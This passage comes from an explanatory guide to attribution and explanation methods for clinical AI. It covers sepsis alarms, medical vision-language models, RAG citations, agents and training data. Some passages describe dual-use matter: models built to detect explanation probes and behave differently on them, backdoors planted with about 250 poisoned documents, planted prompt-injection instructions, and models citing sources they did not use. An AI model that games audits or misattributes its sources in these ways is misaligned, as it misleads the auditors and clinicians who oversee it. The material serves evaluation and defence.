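The replacements also have technical weaknesses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that a fixed reference value allows an exact calculation but can be somewhat arbitrary. According to *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025), a fixed value can create unrealistic records, and so can sampling, because it breaks the links between inputs. For instance, a sampled breathing rate of 12 might be paired with a racing heart and a low oxygen level.

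Sampling only from patients whose other data are similar keeps the records realistic, but it takes more computation and can credit an input that the model ignores. If a nursing note repeats the monitor's figure of 32, this method may credit the note even when the model uses only the monitor, because the two figures nearly always appear together. *InstaSHAP* (2025) observes that fixed values and ordinary sampling have been the easiest to use because they work without significant changes to the model.

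A trained "missing" value works only if the developer included gaps in the training data, and it can fail when a tester removes a combination of inputs that were never missing together in those data. Some researchers instead train a separate model without the source, an option described in *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020). This shows whether a hospital could manage without a sensor, but not how much tonight's score depended on it, because the new model will have learned to rely more on the other inputs.

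A supplier who can't justify choosing one replacement over another can report the range of results, such as "between 18 and 31 points, depending on the comparison." A range is harder to misuse than a single figure, though less tidy.

### Disagreement, impossibility and manipulation

There are many ways to measure an input's influence, and they often disagree. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022), 84% of data scientists said they had met disagreements between explanations in their daily work. Some of these disagreements are harmless because the methods measure different things. For the ward alarm's respiratory reading, a slope of zero and an ablation effect of 31 points are both correct. They become a problem when a display labels either figure "importance".

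Rankings of whole sources may be more consistent across models than the percentages behind them. *Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026) compares each source's contribution in its own diagnostic model with Shapley values from two other classifiers. All three models ranked MRI first on one data set, and behaviour and environment first on another, but the percentages differed. Because the models were separate, their agreement may be stronger evidence about the data than about the reliability of any explanation.

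Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more serious limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the values from any method that is both complete and linear can't in general, on their own, predict how the output responds to a change in an input better than random guessing. A method is complete if the inputs' values add up to the difference between the output and a reference output. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects, each input gets the value it would have had on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, have both properties.

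In the ward alarm, for example, the respiratory reading of 32 has a value of +31, but a higher reading wouldn't raise the score any further. A value of zero can mislead too. Suppose the alarm adds 8 points for a temperature of 38.5 °C and also for 35.5 °C, since sepsis can cause either, and none for 37 °C. If the reference temperature is 38.5 °C and the patient's is 35.5 °C, Integrated Gradients gives temperature a value of zero, even though warming the patient to 37 °C would take 8 points off the score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial analysis in which Shapley values near zero were taken to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival result, an inference that the theorems don't allow.

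These worst-case results apply to flexible classes of models, and the methods work properly on linear ones. Trained models are not chosen to make these methods fail, so SHAP may do better on them than in the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard data sets. They recommend stating the exact question and then querying the model many times. For example, a nurse who wants to know how a respiratory rate of 18 would have changed the output would enter 18 and run the model again.

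Developers can also manipulate explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on SHAP and on LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one case. Both methods give the model artificial records, so a dishonest developer could build a model that recognises such records and behaves well on them, while treating real patients differently. The same trick could work against ablation if its replacements look artificial. Buyers can protect themselves by testing with realistic records that the supplier has never seen.

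Ablation remains a good way to find out whether a particular output, or the decision based on it, would have changed if one source had been absent, corrected or replaced by a stated value. It can't divide credit between overlapping sources or show how much a source should have counted.

### Medical models that answer without the image

The limits of these methods matter less when a tester can remove an entire source and see how the output changes. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, are well suited to this test because a model that reads X-rays should do badly without the X-ray.

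*MM-SHAP* (2022) uses Shapley values to measure the balance between image and text. It adds up the absolute values for the words and for the image patches, then expresses each total as a percentage of the two combined. Text made up 62.4% for a version of the model ALBEF adapted to answer questions, and 56.0% for a version adapted to locate things in pictures. The measure doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so it works even on a model that fails its task. But you can't tell from a text share of 62.4% whether a different image would have changed the answer.

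In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from JAMA. The researchers then selected 175 of the New England Journal questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. On these, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, where guessing would score 20%. When they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without images dropped to 20%, which suggests that the original options had been giving clues.

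GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, mostly because it refused to answer. That score would rank poorly on a leaderboard, but a clinician whose image failed to upload would want the model to refuse.

Many other models don't refuse. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about images they never supplied, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Across six benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without any images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

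Performance fell markedly when Asadi and colleagues told models that the image was missing and asked them to guess. The wording of the request can therefore affect the result, just as the choice of replacement value can, and a tester has to report it. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) varies the replacement, comparing the real image with a blank image, a scrambled image, no image, and a wrong image that looks deceptively similar.

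The effect also varies between models and question sets. In *JMed48k* (2026), which uses Japanese licensing examinations, commercial models scored 77.3% on radiology questions with the images and 68.1% without, a drop of 9.2 points. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), small models lost between 6.9 and 19.6 points without the images, with one falling from 53.9% to 36.5%.

A model that scores well without the image may still use the image when it has one, just as a doctor may guess correctly from a patient's history and still look at the scan. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, designed a test to check whether a model uses the image it is given. They kept each yes-or-no question the same and swapped in another patient's X-ray. Sometimes the new X-ray had the same correct answer as the old one, and sometimes the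 opposite. A model that reads the image properly should keep its answer in the first case and reverse it in the second.

The researchers tested eight systems on 2,548 questions. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the right answer reversed and 13.6% when it didn't, so its changes had almost nothing to do with the finding. Four systems did use the image, changing 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the right answer reversed and 18% to 26% when it didn't, but they still kept roughly half of the answers that had become wrong.

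Ordinary accuracy scores hid much of this. A text-only model scored 55.3% overall, ahead of both LLaVA-Med and Mistral. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, mainly by answering "yes". The systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the part of the X-ray that radiologists had marked, so their confidence was not a useful check either. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

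These percentages come from particular models and question sets, and newer models may do better. Before buying a model, a hospital can repeat the swap test on its own X-rays without access to the model's internals.

### Epic's sepsis model before and after clinicians acted

Hospitals often can't rerun a supplier's model with altered inputs, but *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) investigated the first version of Epic's sepsis model using only its recorded scores. If the model was picking up clinicians' own suspicions from their orders, it should perform much worse before they had ordered anything.

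The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis.

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 |

The last figure is no better than chance. At the hospital's alert threshold, the early scores caught 20% of sepsis cases, and 95% of the patients they flagged never developed sepsis.

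This doesn't prove that the model depended on the orders, because early scores are also based on less data. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 over the same change, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. This rough comparison suggests that more than half of the drop could be due to earlier and thinner data. The rest is consistent with the model depending on orders.

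An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published studies of the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, that found positive effects on patients. The model could have helped patients even if the early scores were poor, since an alarm can speed up treatment that a doctor is already considering. But tests elsewhere also gave modest results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model, with very large differences between sites.

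These figures are now partly out of date. Epic released the second version in November 2022, according to Dutta and colleagues. Wong and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for it, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. The new version's AUROCs were almost as high before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

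The newer model's measured performance also depends on how researchers calculate it. In a preprint covering three hospitals near Boston, Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest relevant score, but 0.62 when they evaluated scores hour by hour. False alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. They tested the model without local tuning, which probably lowered the results. Wong and colleagues studied sites that had tuned the model, where a similar score-by-score analysis gave AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon.

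All of these evaluations used scores the model had already produced. To measure directly how much the model depends on clinicians' orders, evaluators would have to remove the orders and run it again. A hospital could require this test in its contract.

### Choosing a method

A buyer or engineer can choose a method for live inputs in five steps. Training data and passages given to a language model need separate methods.

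1. **Write down the question.** It should name the decision, the source and the replacement, for example: "Would the phone have rung if the respiratory rate had been 18?" If the question is about average dependence across many patients, use permutation and skip the remaining steps.

2. **Establish what access the supplier allows.**

| Access | Methods available |
|---|---|
| Past scores only | Comparisons between situations, such as before and after clinicians' orders, but no influence figure for one patient |
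| Rerunning the model with altered inputs | Ablation, swaps and Shapley values |
| The model's internals | All of these, plus gradients for smooth models, a trained "missing" value and retraining |

3. **Count the sources, grouping those that can fail together.** With up to about 10, run every combination, because the same results give the ablation effects, the interactions and the exact Shapley values. With 10 to 30, ablate each source and each pair. Beyond that, form larger groups or sample random orders.

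4. **Multiply the number of runs by the time each takes.** At 50 milliseconds a run, all 16 combinations for the ward alarm take 0.8 seconds. A system with 20 sources needs about 11 seconds for single sources and pairs, and 100 seconds for 100 random orders. A nurse with half a minute to read a message can't wait for the last of these. The system could instead ablate only the sources with a doubtful status and leave the full analysis for the log.

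5. **Test the method on a fault with a known effect.** Take old records with a correct respiratory rate of 18, change it to 32, and check that the method reports the change in score that the false reading caused. Then repeat the test with two sources altered at once, since a method that handles single faults may still miss a pair that can stand in for each other.

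## Tracing a language model's answer to the documents it was given

The hospital's language model has written "Give gentamicin 400 mg once daily" under one of the ward alarm's warnings and cited a passage from the antibiotic guideline. The model may have learned the dose in training, though a nurse would assume it came from that passage. Ablation can help to settle this, as it did for the respiratory rate, but it is harder here because the output is a sentence and there may be a hundred passages to remove.

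### From a question to a cited answer

A retrieval system first selects the text the model will read. According to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, the most common method divides source texts into chunks, represents each chunk as a list of numbers, and fetches chunks that match the question.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe one such system in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and put the page title at the start of each. For each question, a keyword search picked 30 chunks, a second program reranked them, and the top five went to Command R+, a model the company Cohere trained for this kind of work. The model predicted which chunks were relevant and which to cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote one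 with citations.

The right document may never reach the model, or only part of it may. For example, the model might receive a chunk that contains a dose but not the heading, two paragraphs earlier, that limits the dose to adults with healthy kidneys. Tracing an answer to its passages covers only the passages the model received, so the log should also list what the search found and rejected.

The model also draws on what it learned in training, called its parametric memory. Some systems write the whole answer first and then look for a supporting document. Wallat and colleagues consider those citations unfaithful by design, since the document can't have influenced a sentence that was already written. When a model is given the passages before it answers and writes its own citations, as Command R+ does, the citations may be faithful, but this isn't guaranteed. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls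 faithfulness a critical assumption that nobody has verified.

### Three tests of one citation

The patient in this example weighs 80 kg, and all doses are illustrative.

| Test | How to check | Result for the gentamicin citation |
|---|---|---|
| The document exists | Look it up | Pass: the guideline is on the hospital's system |
| It supports the statement | Read the passage | Pass: it gives 5 mg per kg, which is 400 mg |
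| It caused the statement | Change the passage and run the model again | Fail: the model writes 400 mg whatever dose the passage gives |

The third failure causes harm only when the guideline and the model's memory disagree. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists decide that the dose is too high for older patients and change it to 3 mg per kg for anyone over 65. This patient is 70, so his dose should now be 240 mg. The hospital replaces the old guideline in the search index, but the model still writes 400 mg, perhaps with a citation to the corrected version, and nobody will notice the error unless they open the passage.

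The pharmacists may also want to find everyone who received the old dose because of the guideline. If they search the logged citations, they will find answers that cited the guideline without depending on it and miss any that used it but cited something else.

Changing a passage is usually more informative than deleting it. If the model still writes 400 mg without the passage, its memory was enough to produce that answer, but the passage might have been enough too. Changing the passage's 5 to 3 makes it conflict with the model's memory. If the model then writes 240 mg, it is using the passage, at least when the two conflict. Wallat and colleagues propose a similar condition for faithfulness, which is that if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should either change its statement or get it from somewhere else. A model that still writes 400 mg should therefore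 at least drop the citation.

A passage can also cause a statement without supporting it. Suppose the guideline allows 5 mg per kg a day, split into three doses, and the model writes "5 mg per kg three times a day". *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which looks for the causes of a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for support. Corroborative attribution might find nothing here, because no passage recommends the tripled dose, but contributive attribution would lead to the sentence that the model misread.

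### Deleting passages at random

ContextCite, the method in that paper, estimates which passages caused a statement in five steps.

1. Split the documents into sources, usually single sentences, and keep the answer that the model has already written.
2. Delete a random subset of the sources, with each equally likely to stay or go. Record the probability p that the model would give the original statement from what remains. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
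3. Convert each probability to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so they suit a linear formula better.
4. Fit the formula below, where v is 1 for a source that stayed and 0 for one that was missing. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero.
5. Read each weight w as the influence of its source.

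log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Suppose "5 mg per kg" has a probability of 0.95, or log-odds of 2.94, when every passage is present. If the guideline sentence has a weight of 4, deleting it lowers the log-odds to −1.06 and the probability to about 0.26. If its weight is 0.1, deleting it hardly changes the probability. When every weight is near zero and the statement remains probable, the dose most likely came from the model's memory.

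In one of the paper's examples, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Normally 32 results are too few to fit 98 weights, but it works here because only two sentences mattered much. The formula handles duplicates less well. If the guideline and a ward handout both give the dose and either would be enough, they split the credit, as the two gas detectors did under Shapley values.

The result also depends on which statement the auditor tests. ContextCite holds fixed everything the model wrote before the words under test. If the answer reads "5 mg per kg, which is 400 mg" and an auditor tests only "400 mg", the guideline will seem unimportant, because the model can calculate 400 from its own earlier words. The auditor should test the first place where the dose appears.

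To check the weights, Cohen-Wang, Shah and their co-authors deleted the highest-scoring sources and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They also tested whether the weights predicted the effect of new random deletions. They ran these tests on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including a measure of how similar in meaning each source was to the statement. It also ranked planted malicious instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, so it could help a hospital investigate a tampered document.

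The method needs the probability that the model assigns to a sentence, and a supplier may not provide this. A buyer without that access can still edit a passage and compare the answers.

### Cheaper estimates

Thirty-two extra runs per answer may be acceptable in an audit but too slow at the bedside. One faster method uses attention weights, which the model already calculates to determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Simply averaging these weights is unreliable. In the ContextCite tests, averaging came close to the best results on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

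In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead used a set of deletions to learn how much each of the model's attention components should count. They report that their method, AT2, performs on par with methods that need many deletions and is much more efficient. AT2 suits suppliers more than hospitals because it has to be trained beforehand and uses the model's internal attention weights.

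None of these methods guarantees a maximum error. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, offer a guarantee under one condition. They estimate the effect of deleting each token on its own, with an error proportional to a chosen ε. The number of model evaluations grows in proportion to:

√(log(1/ε)) ÷ ε

Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many evaluations, but beyond a certain document length the number stops growing. The researchers also proved that, with the kind of access they assume, no algorithm can use fewer evaluations by more than a constant factor. Their method combines gradients with random probes of how tokens interact, so it needs access to the model's internals, and each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run.

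The condition is stability, which roughly means that interactions among groups of tokens become negligible fast enough as the groups grow. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on a retrieval task. They also note that researchers disagree on how to partly remove a token and that some methods break the condition. A supplier who quotes the guarantee would have to show that the condition holds for the model being sold.

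### What audits of citations have found

Models may be getting better at citing documents that exist. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* checked 162 references from a GPT-4 tool and could verify the existence of only 60 (37%). *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used orthopaedic guidelines, found that 49.34% of citations were correct in every bibliographic detail. The share of cited documents that exist must be at least that high, because even a typing error counted as a failure. But the two papers used different questions and methods, and neither figure measures whether the documents supported the claims.

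A clinician may see references only if they ask for them. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine chatbots on surgical information. Four consistently gave references without being asked and four gave none, but all nine gave them on request.

SourceCheckup, published in 2025, tested whether cited sources supported the medical statements in models' answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, it found that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model retrieved documents. The article adds that a source must also suit the user's situation. A sound guideline for adults, for example, can be the wrong source for a child's dose.

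A newer model has not obviously solved this. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested models on scientific questions. GPT-5.5 scored highest for relevant answers but only 0.417 for "citation faithfulness", which here measures whether the cited text supports the claims. A pipeline that corrected citations, and declined to answer when the passages lacked the information, scored 0.758. The researchers found no statistically significant improvement in this score from the corrective steps, so something else about the pipeline may explain the gap. They conclude that the leading models answered mostly from memory, which is plausible, but a model that used one passage and cited another would also score badly.

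To look for causal evidence, Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase from Command R+'s answer, pasted it into a document that didn't otherwise support the claim, and ran the model again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. They call this post-rationalization, meaning that the model produces an answer from memory and then cites a document that seems to match.

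In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a control in which they pasted nothing. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is open and much smaller. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

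The control showed that the category behind Wallat and colleagues' 55% is hard to interpret, because a model that already cites a document for another sentence will often cite it again with nothing pasted in. For relevant but uncited documents, the pasted words moved the citation in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, the collection Wallat and colleagues used, and in 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of cases on three other collections.

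The models, the pasted phrases and the scoring all differed, so the fall from 57% to 14% is not evidence of progress. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same base model with rewards for correct answers. None was clearly more faithful than the base model. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

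These percentages also don't measure the share of everyday citations that are unfaithful. When a citation moves to a television plot summary, the model was clearly matching words more than meaning, but its answer may still have come from the original article. Conversely, a model can answer from memory, cite the document that matches best, and keep that citation when someone plants a worse match. Neither study tested the leading models of 2026, so how often those models cite documents they didn't use is unknown.

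A hospital can get closer to measuring its own risk by taking 100 questions about doses, changing the dose in the relevant passage each time, and recording whether the model gives the new dose, gives the old dose while citing the passage, or points out a conflict. If the model never gives the old dose while citing the passage, the hospital can be 95% confident that this happens on less than about 3% of similar questions. Some of the new doses should be absurd, such as 50 mg per kg, because a model that copies an absurd dose is using its source faithfully but would be unsafe on a ward.

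### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, often over dozens of steps. Suppose an agent prepares a gentamicin order for a 50-year-old patient. At step 2 it fetches his weight, 80 kg, from his record. At step 5 it retrieves the guideline, at step 6 it calculates a dose of 400 mg, and at step 9 it places the order. That weight was recorded a year ago, and he now weighs 62 kg, so the dose should be 310 mg.

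The influential source is the tool result at step 2, but ablation could easily miss it. If an auditor deletes that result and recalculates the probability of the order, the probability barely changes, because the agent's sum at step 6 still contains "80 kg". The auditor has to replace the weight and replay everything from step 2 onwards, using simulated tools so that the agent doesn't place a second order. The agent may also act differently in the replay for unrelated reasons, so the auditor needs more than one run.

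Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* that one action can have several sources. When an airline agent cancels a booking, the decision may be based on the company's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the customer's first message. They therefore make the auditor's question part of the input to attribution. Their test collection, A³Bench, contains 1,396 questions about simulated agent runs. The questions cover which policy an action was based on, where a value came from, how a failure spread, or what led to unsafe behaviour.

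Their method needs no access to the agent's own model. A small open model reads the log and compares the real action with an alternative that omits the detail in question, such as proceeding without that booking number. Gradients show which parts of the log push the small model towards the real action, and the method gives extra weight to parts that resemble the question. The table compares the method with older ones on three small models.

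| Method | Runs per question | Seconds per question | Correct source ranked first (Qwen3.5-2B, Granite 3.3-2B, SmolLM3-3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64 | 9.9 to 16.0 | 42%, 38%, 37% |
| Removing one step at a time | About 41 | 9.6 to 12.9 | 45%, 32%, 34% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2.1 to 2.8 | 38%, 57%, 54% |

The new method is much faster, but on Qwen both older methods ranked the correct source first more often. The older methods were also at a disadvantage, because they identify what mattered to the action as a whole and can't take the auditor's question into account.

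A combination of all three small models, with another language model to settle disagreements, found the correct source for 64.5% of questions, in about 7 seconds each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best general model in the comparison, found it for 60.4% in 14 seconds each when given the log and the question. Finding the exact step that caused a failure was harder. On a separate collection of failed runs, the new method was right in 23.8% of computer-generated cases and 15.5% of hand-made ones, although it beat the earlier methods on both.

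Liu and colleagues trace the basis of an agent's action in the visible log. They don't claim to have found causes inside the agent's model, and they say the results should support human judgement, not replace it. If an agent read a policy at step 1 but acted for another reason, the policy would be a plausible but unfaithful source for the action.

A hospital can avoid much of this guesswork for values such as weights and doses when it designs the system. The software could give every tool result an identifier and require each number in an order to include the identifiers of the results it came from. An order for 400 mg would then link to the guideline and to a weight recorded a year earlier, and the system could refuse to submit the order until someone weighed the patient. Explaining why the agent chose gentamicin would still require a replay with altered sources.

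## Tracing an output to the data a model was trained on

If the hospital's language model writes "400 mg" no matter what dose the guideline gives, it probably learned that dose in training. The pharmacists can correct the guideline in an afternoon, but to correct the model they would first need to find the training data it learned the dose from. That might be an old edition of the same guideline that hundreds of websites had copied.

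The ward alarm can have a similar problem. Suppose its developers trained it on 200,000 past hospital stays, 40,000 from each of five hospitals. Hospital E recorded sepsis only when a patient went to intensive care, so the training data lists the sepsis patients it treated successfully on ordinary wards as not having sepsis. Tonight a 60-year-old woman has early sepsis. Checking her live inputs would reveal nothing wrong, because her electrodes are attached, her blood test is an hour old and her notes are accurate. But the model gives her 34, and the phone stays silent. It would have given her 45 if the developers had left out Hospital E's data.

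A very small amount of bad training text can change how a language model behaves. In 2025, Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that replacing one token in 100,000 with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a buyer comparing scores would not have noticed the corruption. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden behaviour, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. The planted behaviour was harmless, and the result may not hold for much larger models or more dangerous behaviours.

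### Retraining without the data

The ideal test for training-data attribution is ablation applied to training:

influence of the data = output of the model trained on everything − output of a model trained without those data

For Hospital E and this patient, the influence is 34 − 45, or −11 points. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats full retraining as the ground truth but calls it intractable in most practical settings. Each retraining also measures the influence of only one set of data.

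Chance complicates the test because training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two models trained on the same data can give the same patient different scores. Suppose her score varies between trainings with a standard deviation of 2 points. Five trainings with Hospital E and five without would measure the 11-point difference with a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is small enough to detect the difference. If the 40,000 records contributed equally, each would account for about 0.0003 points. Measuring one record's effect with a standard error of 0.0001 would take 800 million trainings with the record and as many without it.

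*RL-IF* (2026) describes the same difficulty in models that learn by trial and error, so its tests use groups of 4,096 records. A developer can also fix the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so that only the data differ. The answer then applies to one particular trained model, which matters to a nurse because her patient's score came from a particular model.

### Influence functions

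An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give this formula for the influence of a training example z on a new case z′:

influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

- L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is about one example.
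- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss for the training example. It measures how hard that example pulls on each of the model's parameters.
- H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how firmly the training data as a whole hold the parameters in place. Its inverse, H⁻¹, lets loosely held parameters move further.
- ∇L(z′) measures how much a change in each parameter matters to the new case. The ᵀ means that the formula multiplies matching entries and adds them up.

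Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives an estimate of how much the loss for z′ would have changed if z had been absent from the training data. A positive value means z helped the model with this case.

A model with one parameter shows how this works. For every patient, it predicts a lactate level of 2.0, the average of 100 past results. One of those results is 12.0, a typing error for 1.2. The loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the true level, which makes the curvature 1. For a new patient with a level of 1.0, the gradient is 2 − 1 = 1, and for the mistyped record it is 2 − 12 = −10. The influence is 1 × 1 × (−10) = −10, so removing the record should lower the new patient's loss by 10 ÷ 100 = 0.10. Recalculating the average without the record lowers it by 0.096.

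The estimate is this good because the model is simple. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the loss rises in every direction, and developers rarely train large neural networks that far. The Hessian is also too big to use directly, since a model with a billion parameters would need one with 10¹⁸ entries. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes two common shortcuts. The usual simplified form of TracIn leaves out the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients. TRAK compresses the gradients with a random matrix, then corrects for curvature using a rough estimate.

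### Following the training run

Other methods retrace the steps that produced the model instead of relying on its final parameters. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom fix the data order and random choices of a training run, then work backwards through it. They first calculate how the output would respond to a small change in the final parameters. At each earlier step, they reload the model's state and the examples it was learning from, calculate how much each example contributed, and carry the remaining effect back to the previous step. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions over the whole run.

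One such replay measures the influence of every training example on a single output, and it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Tracing 1,000 outputs therefore takes 1,000 replays. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by replaying weighted mixtures of outputs and using the results to estimate how much each training example influenced each output. The researchers report that this method outperforms existing alternatives with the same number of replays on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

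### Finding matching text

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a much simpler approach. It searches the several trillion tokens of text used to train the institute's OLMo models for long passages that match an answer word for word, and returns them within seconds. This is possible because the institute publishes its training data.

A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that they influenced the answer. If a model writes "5 mg per kg once daily", OLMoTrace might find a web page with that phrase, but the model could have written the same thing without that page because thousands of others recommend the dose. A page that taught the model the dose in different words would not appear. OLMoTrace's developers warn against treating the matches as causes. A wrong dose that appears word for word in the training data is still a good lead for an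 investigator.

### How close the estimates come to retraining

To check an attribution method, testers remove a random part of the training data, retrain the model and record how its output changes. They repeat this with different random parts and compare the actual changes with those the method predicted. A rank correlation of 1 means the method put the changes in the right order, and 0 means its order was no better than chance. Retraining takes so much computing that researchers share the results. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reuses published results from retraining GPT-2, an old, small language model, 100 times, each time on half the training text.

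When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC's correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The Gemma test covered only the examples used to fine-tune the model, not the much larger body of text it was first trained on.

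MAGIC becomes less accurate as testers remove more data, because it estimates the effect of a removal by extending the effect of a tiny change in a straight line. Ilyas and Engstrom tested removals of up to 20%, which is also Hospital E's share of the ward alarm's data. The effect of removing Hospital E's records would probably be harder to estimate than the removals they tested, since the records aren't a random sample and share a recording habit.

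Correlations also depend on how the developer trained the model. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analyses errors in methods that follow the training run. Most of these methods assume the developer used SGD, a simple optimizer (the rule for updating the model's parameters), but most modern developers use AdamW, which is more complicated. The researchers trained four models with AdamW and compared the usual formula with one they had adapted to AdamW. They also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

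| Model | Highest learning rate: SGD formula | Highest learning rate: AdamW formula | Lowest learning rate: SGD formula | Lowest learning rate: AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit classifier | 0.075 | 0.205 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional digit classifier | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.372 | 0.734 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.156 | 0.276 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

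The estimates here were of the effect of leaving one example out of a single training step, so these figures are not comparable with MAGIC's. In the table, matching the formula to the optimizer always helped, but a high learning rate could still make the estimates almost useless. Errors also accumulated over the training steps that followed, so estimates were best for examples used near the end of training. A hospital that briefly fine-tunes a model on its own records may therefore be able to trace the effect of those records much better than the effect of earlier training data.

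Deng and colleagues also found a way to predict which examples' scores would be least accurate, without retraining. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error, though they tested it only on the digit classifiers. The largest model they tested had about a billion parameters, so these results don't show how well the methods work on the leading models of 2026.

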